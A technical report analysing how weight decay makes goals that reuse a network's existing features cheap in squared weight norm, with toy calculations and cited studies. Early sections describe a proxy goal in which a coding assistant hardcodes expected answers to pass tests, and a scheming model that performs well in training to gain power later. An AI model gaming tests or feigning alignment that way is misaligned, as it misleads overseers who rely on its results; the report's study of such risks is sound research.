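# The weight-norm cost of goals that reuse a model's existing features

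## What does it mean for a goal to cost weight norm?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights or more. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The sum of the squares of all the weights is the network's squared weight norm, a rough measure of how complicated the network is.

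Some researchers fear that training will give AI systems unintended goals, partly because these may be simpler than the intended ones. Whether they are simpler depends on how much each goal adds to a network that already represents a great deal about the world. A goal's norm cost is that addition, measured in squared weights.

### A network with four weights

Suppose a small network receives two facts about a text. The number x₁ is 1 if the text names a drug and 0 if it does not; x₂ does the same for diseases. Inside the network, one unit combines them:

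h = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

The value h is high when the text is about medicine. Two later parts of the network take h as input. One multiplies it by 0.8 and uses the result to raise the probability of the word "dose", and the other multiplies it by 0.6 to raise the probability of "patient".

Here h is a feature, a quantity that the network computes internally and that later parts can use. Each later part that takes h as input is a reader, and it multiplies h by a number called its gain, g. A circuit is a set of connected weights that together carry out some computation. The four weights in this example form a circuit with a squared norm of 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.36 = 2.

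Adding a third reader with a gain of 0.5 raises the squared norm to 2.25, or slightly less once the other weights readjust. A separate circuit that computed the same quantity for this reader alone would add about 1, roughly four times as much. The marginal norm cost of a new function is the increase in the smallest squared norm the network needs when it must perform that function as well as its existing ones.

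*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, explains that single units in real networks often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features in patterns across many units. Strengthening or suppressing a feature should also change the behaviour that goes with its concept, which the survey uses as a causal test. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, components read from and write to a shared channel called the residual stream. Many later layers can read a feature that one layer writes there.

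A network's world model is the set of features and circuits it uses to represent and predict its surroundings, whatever its goal. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. On their definition, a network contains a world model only if some simple function, for instance a linear one, recovers the relevant facts from its internal state. This condition affects how much weight norm a goal needs, because if a linear function can recover a fact, a later part of the network can read that fact with a single layer of weights.

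### How training pushes the norm down

Most training runs include weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. In plain gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, it amounts to adding a penalty to the error:

total = L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

L(θ) is the error on the training data, θ is the list of all weights, ‖θ‖² is its squared norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single weight w, the slope of λw² is 2λw, so the penalty shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step.

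A network with only two weights shows the effect. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained the model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reached roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps, where the model doubles its second input. Over the next few hundred steps they drifted to about (1, 1), where the model adds its inputs. Both pairs fit the example, but the first has a squared norm of 4 and the second a squared norm of 2, so weight decay alone drove the change from doubling to adding.

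Musat also proves a general version. In the limit of very small steps and very weak decay, a network that has fitted its data moves along the set of perfect fits in the direction that shrinks the norm fastest. Because this result covers only the direction of movement, it does not guarantee that a large network reaches the smallest norm anywhere on that set.

### Three goals for one assistant

Suppose developers train a coding assistant by rewarding it for passing test cases and for answers that a second model scores highly. This example comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Several quite different goals could lead the assistant to do well in training.

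An aligned goal is the one the developers intended, such as writing code that does what the user asked for. A proxy goal is a different goal that correlates with good performance in training, and the model pursues it without any plan to deceive. For example, the model might aim to make the tests pass. That usually requires working code, but sometimes the model can do it by writing the expected answers directly into the program. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, includes this as one of its examples.

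A scheming goal is a longer-term goal that leads the model to perform well in training in order to gain power later. A common example is a model whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the long run. It writes good code because developers deploy models that write good code, and a deployed model has more chances to bring about paperclips. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) points out in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that such a model and an aligned one behave identically during training, so test scores cannot distinguish them.

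Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out an argument from simplicity, though he gives it little independent weight. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power, then a vast range of long-term goals would motivate a model to do so, such as making paperclips or hydrogen. The goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. So if training favours simple models, it may produce a schemer, because there are far more scheming goals among which to find a very simple one.

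### Which kind of simplicity?

The argument is hard to assess without a definition of "simple", and people have used different ones. Hubinger's measure, as Carlsmith reports it, is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so the result depends on the language chosen. Carlsmith often prefers to ask how many parameters (weights) the network uses to encode the algorithm, but he leaves open how to count them.

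This report is about another property, a small squared norm. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of the weights, and weight decay acts on it directly. A small squared norm doesn't necessarily mean few weights, because a hundred weights of 0.1 have the same squared norm as a single weight of 1.

Musat (2026) proves a link between small norms and short programs in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The proof covers looped networks, which apply the same layers over and over, when their weights can take only a fixed set of values. Let K be the length of the shortest program that computes some function. The smallest norm of a network computing that function, in suitable units, approaches K / log₂K as K grows.

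This theorem is not a reliable basis for comparing goals, because it shows only that the ratio of the two quantities tends to one. Two models that share an enormous world model and differ only in a small goal could both satisfy the theorem even if their norms and their program lengths ranked them in opposite orders. Comparing goals requires looking at the weights that differ.

### Adding up the squares

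Fortunately, the squared norm makes this easy, because it is a plain sum with one term per weight. Let S be the summed squares of the weights that two models have in common, and let A and B be the summed squares of the weights peculiar to each. Then:

(S + A) − (S + B) = A − B

The shared part cancels, however large it is. A ledger with invented numbers shows the same thing for two models that differ only in their goals:

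| Squared norm | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| World model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Planning | 400 | 400 |
| Goal | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 10,403 | 10,402 |

Model B's squared weight norm is smaller by 1, and it would still be smaller by 1 if the world model contributed ten million to the total. The ordinary norm is the square root of that total, so the gap between the two models' ordinary norms is about 0.005 and shrinks further as the world model grows. The training penalty λ‖θ‖² uses the squared norm, so the two models' penalties differ by λ.

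Hubinger's analysis has the same three lines but measures them by program length instead of squared weights, and only the goal line differs between his models. In a real network, the lines need not correspond to separate parts. A model may have a dedicated goal circuit, meaning weights that exist only to compute and pass on what the model aims at. Or its goal may be diffuse, with no circuit of its own, and consist of many small readings of features that serve other purposes. The goal line for a diffuse goal is the sum of the squared weights that do those readings.

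The first two lines may not always match, either. Carlsmith objects that a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip, such as working out why good performance serves its long-term goal and when to stop cooperating. This may take extra weights. If Model B is the schemer and its planning adds 402 instead of 400, its total rises to 10,404 and Model A has the lower total. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that talk of simplicity usually covers only the goal and leaves out the other weights involved in goal-directed behaviour, which a sum over all weights includes.

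The shared weights cancel only if they have the same values in both models. If a new goal leads the network to strengthen an existing feature, the weights behind that feature change too. Marginal norm cost includes this change because it compares the smallest achievable totals.

### When would a cheaper goal win?

Weight norm alone determines which candidate has the lower total only if the candidates fit the training data equally well. If λ is 0.0001, a norm advantage of 1 reduces the total by only 0.0001, so a candidate with larger weights still has the lower total if its error is lower by more than that. Candidates can easily differ in fit. For example, if some of the coding assistant's test cases are faulty, a model that aims at passing tests will collect more reward than one that aims at correct code, regardless of the weight norm each goal requires.

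When two circuits fit the training data about equally well, there is good evidence from small networks that norm can determine which one a network uses. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a delay known as grokking. They proposed that both circuits fit the examples, but the general rule needs less norm to produce equally strong outputs, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. The norm needed for memorising grows with every added example, while the norm needed for the general rule stays the same, so memorising should need less norm on very small datasets. Varma and colleagues tested this by further training networks that had already learned the rule, using fewer examples. The networks went back to memorising, as predicted.

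The comparison also assumes that the norm penalty is strong enough to matter, which is an open empirical question for large models. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay helps modern networks by changing the course of training, and never as a direct preference for small weights. Even small networks can learn a general rule without a falling norm. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay learned arithmetic rules while their norms grew.

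For language models, the effect of weight decay seems to depend largely on how often training repeats its data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) included experiments on standard language models with a billion weights. Removing weight decay did no harm when the models were trained on each text once, but it badly damaged performance when they were trained on the same texts 96 times. Large models are commonly trained in a single pass, which counts against a strong role for the norm there. However, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that training language models with more decay made concepts easier to separate with a linear function of the model's internal state. It also made the models better at learning new tasks afterwards, in some cases even when their error after the initial training was higher.

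## Why is a shared feature paid for only once, and what does a second use cost?

In the four-weight network, a third reader of the medical feature h had about a quarter of the weight-norm cost that a separate circuit would have had. The exact cost follows from the fact that, for many units, a network can make a feature larger and its readers' weights smaller without changing anything it computes.

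### The cheapest way to scale a unit

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU doubles its output, and halving all the weights out of it then cancels the change for the rest of the network. The same is true for any other positive factor, if the outgoing weights are divided by it. Linear units such as h, which output the weighted sum itself, also have this property. Mathematicians call units that have it homogeneous.

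Rescaling changes the squared norm but not the function. The weights into h are 0.6 and 0.8, and the weights out of it are 0.8 and 0.6, so the squares in each pair sum to 1. If the incoming weights double and the outgoing weights halve, these sums become 4 and 0.25, and the total rises from 2 to 4.25. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing weights also gives 4.25.

To find the best scaling in general, let a be the length of a unit's incoming weights, meaning the square root of their summed squares, and let b be the length of its outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c gives a squared norm of

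c²a² + b²/c² = (ca − b/c)² + 2ab

The squared bracket cannot be negative, so the total is at least 2ab. It equals 2ab when the two lengths are equal, that is, when ca = b/c.

A network with the smallest possible squared norm for its function therefore has incoming and outgoing weight vectors of equal length at every homogeneous unit. Otherwise, rescaling an unbalanced unit would lower the norm without changing the function. This is the neural balance theorem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *PathProx* that it holds for every homogeneous unit in any network architecture.

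In practice, weight decay brings a unit into balance. When training follows only the error, in very small steps, each step changes the squared lengths of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights by the same amount, so any gap between them persists. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves this for fully connected and convolutional networks. Weight decay shrinks both squared lengths by the same fraction, so the gap shrinks too. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a two-layer ReLU network the gap falls exponentially, at a rate proportional to the strength of the decay.

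### The cost of one more reader

A network can make a feature larger and its readers' weights smaller without changing the result, so a raw outgoing weight is a poor measure of how strongly a reader responds. A convenient common scale for the gains sets the length of the incoming weights to 1, as it already is for h. The existing use G is the square root of the sum of the squared gains on that scale. G equals the product ab however the network scales the unit, so a balanced unit costs 2G. For h, the gains of 0.8 and 0.6 give G = 1 and a cost of 2, as before.

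A new reader with gain g raises the existing use from G to √(G² + g²). The unit now costs 2√(G² + g²), and the marginal norm cost is the difference:

2(√(G² + g²) − G) = 2g² / (√(G² + g²) + G)

The marginal cost is never more than g²/G, and it is close to g²/G when g is small, because the denominator on the right is then close to 2G. For h and its third reader, whose gain is 0.5, the marginal cost is 0.236, so the total after readjustment is 2.236 instead of 2.25.

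A separate copy of the unit would have only the new reader. Its use would be g and its cost 2g. With G = 10 and g = 1, the new reader adds 2(√101 − 10), or about 0.10, while a separate copy adds 2. The gap widens as existing use grows:

| Existing use (G) | Cost of a new reader with gain 1 | Cost of a separate copy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2 |
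| 100 | 0.01 | 2 |

Suppose the coding assistant's world model has a feature that tracks whether a program will pass its tests, and many parts of the network already use it to predict text, with G = 10. A goal that reads this feature with a gain of 1 adds 0.10 to the squared norm, whereas a goal that needs its own copy of the same unit adds 2.

The new reader adds so little to the total squared weight because heavy use has already made the feature large. At G = 10, the balanced unit's incoming weights have a squared length of 10, so the feature is about 3.2 times as large as it would be on the common scale. A reader can therefore reach a gain of 1 with a weight of only 0.32, whose square is 0.1. Rebalancing then reduces this increase slightly, from 0.1 to 0.0998, as the squared length of the incoming weights rises from 10 to 10.05 and that of the existing readers' weights falls from 10 to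 9.95.

Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021), in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*, describe the same effect as a fall in "marginal regularization costs". In their example, two outputs each use a feature with strength 100, and a third output begins to use it with strength 1. The length of the three strengths, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, rises by about 0.0035. It would rise by 1 if the other two outputs did not use the feature. Heiss and colleagues attribute the difference to the square root. They prove that under a penalty of plain squares, training several outputs together gives exactly the same functions as training each one alone. A network whose first layer is random and fixed behaves this way, because the size of a feature there does not depend on how much the later layer uses it.

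Two other papers derive the same formula. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) studied networks that learn two tasks at once. They found that using a feature adds a penalty of 2g if the other task does not use it, and that the added penalty approaches g²/G if the other task uses it heavily. In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) found that, in networks with many tasks, the penalty on one task's use of a unit is approximately the square of that use divided by the unit's total use. All of these derivations start from the same rescaling, so their agreement is a check on the algebra but not evidence about what training achieves.

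### When the discount is small

The formula assumes that the reader is new. If a feature has a single reader with a gain of 10, raising that gain to 11 costs the full 2, the same as a separate copy. If the feature has a hundred readers, each with a gain of 1, G is still 10, but raising one of those gains to 2 costs only about 0.30. Heiss and colleagues give the general rule that the cost of a small increase in one reader's gain is proportional to that reader's share of the total, g/G. So a goal that works by strengthening a feature's dominant reader costs little or no less than one that uses a separate copy.

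Sharing also saves little, relative to the total, when the new reader responds much more strongly than all the existing ones together. It can never save more than 2G, the unit's whole weight-norm cost before the new reader was added. With G = 10 and g = 100, the new reader adds 181 to that cost, while a separate copy would add 200.

### How weight decay becomes a group lasso

In a network with one hidden layer of homogeneous units, every weight belongs to exactly one unit. After balancing, the squared norm of the whole network is therefore

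‖θ‖² = 2(G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + …)

where each G is the square root of one feature's summed squared gains. Statisticians know this penalty as the group lasso. It favours few features, each with many readers. Suppose two readers each need a gain of 1 from the same quantity. If they share one feature, the cost is 2√2, or about 2.83, and if each has its own feature the cost is 4. A penalty that simply added up the squared gains would be 2 in both cases.

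This is surprising because weight decay looks like an ordinary penalty on squares, which in a linear model shrinks coefficients but does not usually remove any. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, attribute the difference to rescaling. Suppose the network barely needs a feature, with G = 0.01. Under a penalty of plain squares, removing the feature would lower the penalty by only 0.0001, so even slight usefulness would keep it in place. Under the group lasso, removing it lowers the penalty by 0.02, two hundred times as much. According to Parhi and Nowak, an early version of this result appeared in 1998 but became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015.

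In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden units is an outgoing weight of one and an incoming weight of the other, so adding up 2G for every unit would count it twice. Parhi and Nowak's formula for deep networks corrects for this by counting G for each unit and adding half the squared weights of the first and last layers. The penalty still contains unsquared lengths, so it still favours few active units. However, a new reader in the middle of a deep network also changes the incoming length of the unit that does the reading, and that unit then has to rebalance too, so the marginal formula is an approximation in this case.

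### Merging two nearly identical units

A network in training is more likely to contain two units that compute almost the same thing for different purposes than two exact copies. In *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) consider two units with incoming weights of length 1 that contribute to entirely separate sets of outputs. They prove that if the two units' incoming weights are close enough, deleting one unit and using the other for both sets of outputs strictly lowers the sum of the error and the norm penalty.

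The proof uses the triangle inequality. Each unit's outgoing weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the two arrows are at right angles because the units serve different outputs. Merging the units adds the arrows, which gives the long side of a right-angled triangle. That side is always shorter than the other two combined. If the units have uses of 3 and 4, their total weight-norm cost is 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 14 when separate and 2 × 5 = 10 when merged.

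The merger also changes the network's outputs slightly, because the surviving unit is not identical to the deleted one. This change shrinks towards zero as the two units' incoming weights approach each other, while the saving stays fixed. So if the measure of error is continuous, the added error is smaller than the saving when the weights are close enough. How close they must be depends on the training data and on λ, the strength of the penalty.

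The saving from merging depends on the right angle between the arrows. If two identical units serve the same outputs in the same proportions, their arrows point the same way, the triangle is flat, and merging saves nothing. The weight-decay penalty is the same for one such unit as for a dozen weaker copies of it.

Shenouda and colleagues tested in a simulation whether weight decay favors sharing. They drew 50 random points in two dimensions and used a random ReLU network with five units to give each point three labels. They then trained networks with 150 units to reproduce the labels, for two million steps each, and counted the units that stayed active, meaning that their outgoing weights had not shrunk to almost nothing. With weight decay, 5 units stayed active, and all three outputs used them. With an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares,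 85 units stayed active, compared with 130 when there was no penalty.

Weight decay thus reduced the network to the size of the one that had produced the labels. The comparison with the ℓ1 penalty is less clean because the two penalties had different strengths. Shenouda and colleagues made each as strong as it could be while the network still fitted the data, with a λ of 10⁻⁶ for weight decay and 10⁻⁹ for the ℓ1 penalty. This difference in strength does not affect the contrast between 5 units and 130.

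The three sets of labels all came from the same five units, but tasks can share units without being related. Nakhleh and colleagues studied ReLU networks with one input and several outputs. They prove that, even when the labels for different outputs are unrelated, the network with the smallest norm almost always joins each output's data points with straight lines. Each unit puts a bend at one position along the input, and fitting N data points takes at most N − 1 bends, which all the outputs share.

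The second output can also change what the first one learns. When Nakhleh and colleagues trained a network on five data points alone, three random starting points led to three different curves, all with the same norm. When they added a second output with random labels, all three led to the same straight-line solution for the original five points. A goal therefore need not resemble a prediction task to share that task's features, but sharing may influence which version of the goal the network learns.

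### How far "paid for once" holds

A second use adds little to the weight-norm cost, but many such uses add up. If a hundred new readers with gains of 1 are added to a feature with G = 10, its cost rises from 20 to about 28.3. Each new reader adds about 0.08 on average, a little less than the first one did, because the earlier ones have already increased G. While a reader's gain is small, its cost grows with the square of that gain, so spreading a goal over several features can reduce the total cost. These figures assume a penalty that measures weights from zero, and would be different if it measured them from their pretrained values.

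Merging features that are similar but not identical saves norm but can increase error. In the example with uses of 3 and 4, merging saves 4 units of squared norm, so if λ is 0.0001, it is worthwhile only if it increases the error by at most 0.0004. Suppose a network has a feature for text about medicine, and a goal depends on whether the text gives sound medical advice. The two often go together, but if the training set contained enough bad medical advice, merging them would increase the error by more than it reduced the norm penalty. The goal would then need its own unit, which would add the full 2g to the squared norm.

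Lippl and Lindsey found a similar limit. In their analysis, a ReLU network that learns two tasks together cannot partially share a feature, and it represents correlated features with entirely separate units. They tested this on tasks whose features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. Learning both tasks together beat learning the main task alone only when the main task had few training examples. When the features were identical, joint training had a clear advantage.

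Finally, ordinary training may not reach the smallest achievable norm. Yang and colleagues report that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions that theory predicts, and designed a different training algorithm to find them faster. Shenouda and colleagues measured this gap in two image classifiers trained with weight decay. They kept the features in the last hidden layer and recalculated the outgoing weights by solving the group lasso problem directly.

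In AlexNet, this procedure reduced the layer from 4,096 units to 555 and the squared norm of the whole network from 1,141.5 to 961.5, while accuracy on new images fell only from 72.17% to 72.14%. About a sixth of the trained network's squared norm was therefore unnecessary. In VGG-19, the same procedure cut the layer from 512 units to 99, but the squared norm fell by only 0.2%. Training had already come close to the lowest-norm solution, even though it used five times as many units as needed.

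Training time may be part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues trained a network of 200 ReLUs with weight decay on four data points. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, while the units' incoming weights still pointed in widely scattered directions. The sizes of the units stabilized after about 16,000 passes. The units gathered into tight groups only later, with each group acting as a single unit, and by 80,000 passes the network closely matched the function that generated the data. On other functions, the units formed more groups than the function required.

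## When is a goal cheaper spread over many features than held in its own circuit?

Reading a heavily used feature at gain g has a weight-norm cost of about g²/G, so two readings at half the gain together have half the cost of one at full gain. Spreading a goal over many such features therefore lowers the cost if they all carry the same signal. If each carries a different piece of information that the goal needs, every extra feature raises the cost. If the network has to build the features from scratch, splitting them into more copies doesn't change the cost.

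A toy model makes this precise. All its units are linear, its existing features all have the same existing use G unless stated otherwise, and the goal's gains are small compared with G, so g²/G is a good approximation. The model indicates which way weight decay pushes, but real networks are more complicated, so its exact numbers do not carry over to language models.

### Ten features with the same signal

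Suppose the coding assistant's network has ten features that all track whether a program will pass its tests, and a goal needs this signal with a total gain of 1. The goal could read one feature with a gain of 1 or all ten with a gain of 0.1 each. In general, reading k such features at a gain of g/k costs

k × (g/k)² / G = g² / (kG)

With G = 10, the ten small readings cost 0.01 in total, while the single large one costs 0.10. If the features differ in existing use, the lowest-cost split gives each one a gain proportional to its use, and the total cost is g² divided by the sum of the uses. For two features with uses of 9 and 1, the best gains are 0.9 and 0.1, which together cost 0.100, compared with 0.111 for reading the first feature alone.

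Statisticians know this effect from ridge regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of variables while penalising the squares of the coefficients. As Hastie explains in *Ridge Regularization* (2020), ridge regression gives identical variables equal coefficients that add up to roughly what a single variable would get, so ten identical variables get about a tenth each. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* contrasts this with the lasso, which penalises absolute values. The ridge penalty pushes each coefficient towards zero with a force proportional to its size, while the lasso pushes every nonzero coefficient with the same force. Moving some weight from a large coefficient to a small one therefore lowers the ridge penalty but leaves the lasso penalty unchanged.

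The ten coefficients add up to slightly more than the single one, because splitting the signal across them lowers the penalty for using it. Suppose a perfect fit needs a total coefficient of 1, and a total of s gives an error of (1 − s)². A ridge penalty of strength 0.1 then shrinks the total to 0.91 with one variable, but only to 0.99 with ten. Redundant features would likewise lead training to a slightly stronger goal.

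The features need not be exact duplicates. Hastie notes that ridge regression also pulls the coefficients of correlated variables towards each other. When programs classify documents by the words in them, for example, synonyms cause trouble for methods that select a few variables, but less for ridge regression, which includes them all. Similarly, if a network had separate features for "doctor" and "physician", a goal about medicine could use one or both, and using both would give a lower squared norm.

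There is some evidence that readings in a network behave like ridge coefficients. Nakhleh and colleagues derived an approximate cost for networks with many tasks. It is a ridge penalty that is smaller for reading heavily used features, and they prove that the approximation improves as the number of tasks grows. In a network with only one task, the cost is a lasso penalty instead.

They also extended their one-input experiment to two inputs, with eight data points at the corners of two nested squares and 100 extra tasks with random labels. Again, the extra tasks led different networks to nearly the same solution for the first task. That solution closely resembled ridge regression on a fixed set of features that another network had learned from 100 random tasks. A goal in a language model would be one of very many uses of its features, so the many-task result is the more relevant one.

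However, a network with the smallest possible norm would not keep ten features that one could replace. Suppose each of the ten has G = 10 and its own readers. Their combined weight-norm cost is 200. Merging them, as in the proof by Shenouda and colleagues, leaves one feature with an existing use of about 31.6 and a cost of 63. This raises the cost of the goal's reading from 0.01 to 0.03 but lowers the network's total cost by 137. If all ten features instead serve the same readers in the same proportions, merging them into one feature with G = 100 leaves the total unchanged, and the cost of the goal's reading is still 0.01. In both cases, once the network has reached its lowest norm, reading one feature can keep the goal's cost as low as reading ten.

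The reduction in weight norm from redundancy therefore matters mainly in networks that still contain duplicates. Such networks may be common, given how many surplus units Shenouda and colleagues found in trained image classifiers. Some training methods also make duplicates useful. Dropout, for example, randomly switches units off during training, so the remaining ones have to stand in for them. Hastie shows that dropout in linear regression is a form of ridge penalty.

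### Ten features with different signals

Now suppose the assistant's goal is to write good code, and that this depends on ten different features, such as whether the program runs and whether it is secure. None of them can replace another, so the goal has to read each one at full gain. Reading k features with a gain of g each costs

kg² / G

With G = 10 and g = 1, the weight-norm penalty is about 1 for ten features and about 0.5 for five. The penalty now grows with the number of features, so if two goals fit the training data equally well, weight decay favours the one that needs fewer.

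The goal may add much less to the squared weight norm if the world model already combines these features. For example, one unit might add them up to predict whether a reviewer will approve the code. If this summary unit is balanced and has an existing use of 10, the squares of its ten incoming weights sum to 10, so each weight is 1. Reading the ten features directly takes ten weights of about 0.32, which add 1 to the squared norm. A single weight of 0.32 on the summary unit has the same effect and adds 0.1.

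In general, reading a summary takes 1/Gₛ times as much weight norm as reading its inputs directly, where Gₛ is the summary's own existing use. If the network hardly uses the summary, so that Gₛ is below 1, reading it takes more weight norm than reading the inputs. An approximate summary can still help if its use is high enough. If its incoming weights have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the combination needed for the goal, the model can read the summary and correct the difference with small direct readings, for a total of about 0.19. Leaving out the correction would roughly halve this total but give the model a slightly different goal.

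### Features that do not exist yet

If no existing feature carries what the goal needs, the network has to build a new unit, which costs 2g. Splitting that unit into k weaker copies, each with a gain of g/k, costs

k × 2g/k = 2g

For example, a single new unit with a gain of 1 has an incoming length of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, so the squares add up to 2. If ten copies share that gain, each has an incoming length and an outgoing weight of about 0.32, and the squares still add up to 2. The penalty on each new unit is proportional to its gain, as under the lasso, so spreading the gain over more new units doesn't reduce the total.

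Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that a network can gradually merge such copies into one unit while the sum of error and norm penalty stays constant. They also prove that, wherever gradient-based training can come to rest, two units that respond to the same training examples and push the output the same way must point in exactly the same direction. A new goal circuit might then occupy one unit or ten identical ones, depending on something other than the norm, such as the network's starting weights.

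A single network can reuse features from another task while learning new ones. Lippl and Lindsey simulated pairs of tasks that each depended on 40 of 1,000 input features and shared 20 or 30 of them. Networks that learned both tasks together did better on the main task than networks that learned it alone, so they benefited from the shared features. They also did better than networks that could only reweight the other task's fixed features, which suggests that they also learned the features the other task lacked.

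Between these extremes, the cost of a new reading grows as the new gain, g, raised to a power between 1 and 2. The power is close to 2 when the feature's existing use, G, is much larger than g, about 1.7 when they are equal, and close to 1 when the feature is almost unused. Lippl and Lindsey prove that this power also determines how quickly the cost falls as existing use grows. Doubling both g and G doubles the cost, so the two exponents must add up to 1. If the cost locally grows as g^1.7, for example, it scales with existing use as G^−0.7. Spreading a goal over duplicates of a feature therefore reduces the cost most when heavy use has already made that feature less costly to read.

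### One signal for many places

So far the goal has influenced only one later part of the network, but a goal that guides an agent would have to influence many. In the coding assistant, it might affect which function the model writes next, whether the model runs the tests and when it stops.

Let m be the number of places the goal must influence. Let q be the weight-norm cost of one direct reading, which is the sum of the squared weights that one place uses to read everything the goal depends on. In the examples above, q is 0.01 for ten redundant features, 0.1 for a single feature and 1 for ten features with different signals. If every place does its own reading, the goal's total weight-norm cost is mq.

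Alternatively, one new unit can compute the signal once and broadcast it to every place. If the unit's incoming weights are c times as large as those of a direct reading, their squares sum to c²q. Each of the m places then needs a weight of 1/c to receive the signal at the right strength. The total is

c²q + m/c²

By the same argument as for balancing a unit, this is smallest when the two terms are equal, and it then comes to 2√(mq). The new unit and its connections are a dedicated goal circuit. This circuit is cheaper than direct reading when 2√(mq) is less than mq, that is, when mq is greater than 4. With q = 1:

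| Places to influence (m) | Direct reading (mq) | Dedicated circuit (2√(mq)) | Cheaper option |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Direct reading |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 25 | 25 | 10 | Dedicated circuit |

With 25 places, the circuit's incoming weights have a summed square of 5, five times that of a single direct reading. This strengthens the signal enough that each place needs a squared weight of only 0.2, which adds another 5 across the 25 places.

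Pressure towards a small squared norm therefore favours a diffuse goal when the goal's influence is weak or local, and a dedicated goal circuit when its influence is strong and widespread. The two have equal squared norms when m = 4/q, which is 4 places for the goal that needs ten different features, 40 for the goal that reads one existing feature, and 400 for the goal that can draw on ten redundant ones. The easier a goal is to read from the world model, the more places it must influence before a dedicated circuit has the smaller norm.

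The change from one form to the other is gradual, because a network can use both. Suppose direct readings supply a fraction p of the signal and a circuit supplies the rest. The cost is then

p²mq + 2(1 − p)√(mq)

If mq is at most 1, using direct readings alone gives the lowest weight-norm cost. Above that, the best value of p is 1/√(mq), and the total cost is 2√(mq) − 1. When mq = 4, the two pure forms tie at a cost of 4, while a half-and-half mixture has a cost of 3. When mq = 25, the best arrangement passes 80% of the signal through the circuit, for a total cost of 9. So in this model a goal with moderately strong influence should be partly diffuse and partly dedicated.

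### Strength, variety and heavy reading

m is a simple count of places only when every place needs the signal at the same strength. Otherwise, each place counts in proportion to the square of the strength it needs. A goal that influences 100 places at a tenth of full strength has m = 1, and with q = 1 it adds less weight norm as a diffuse goal than in its own circuit.

One place that needs the signal at five times full strength counts as much as 25 places that need it at full strength, so a dedicated circuit can have a smaller weight norm there too. Two weights in sequence multiply each other, so they can amplify the signal with a smaller sum of squares than a single weight. A single weight of 5 has a square of 25, while two successive weights of √5 also multiply the signal by 5, and their squares sum to only 10.

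A dedicated circuit also saves norm only if the places need the same signal. Suppose 25 places need 25 unrelated signals, each with q = 1. Direct reading takes 25 units of norm, while a separate circuit for each place would take 50. If the places instead form five groups of five, each sharing one signal, five circuits take about 22.4, slightly less than direct reading. Each shared signal has to pass the threshold of 4 on its own. A goal that requires different information when the model is planning than when it is choosing words could therefore remain diffuse even if its total influence is large.

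The approximation g²/G overstates the cost of direct reading once the goal becomes a large part of a feature's use. For a goal that reads a single feature with G = 10, the exact formula makes direct reading and a dedicated circuit equal in cost at mq of about 4.6, rather than 4. At mq = 25, direct reading costs 17.4 instead of 25, and a dedicated circuit costs 9.4 instead of 10. The circuit's cost is still much lower, but the difference shrinks from 15 to 8.

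### The same rule for whole matrices

The direct readings of all m places form a matrix of weights, and weight decay penalises the squares of its entries. A dedicated circuit replaces this matrix with the product of two matrices, one that computes the signal and one that broadcasts it. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) show in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that penalising the squares of the entries in both factors is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm of their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of the product's singular values, which measure the strengths of the separate signals it carries.

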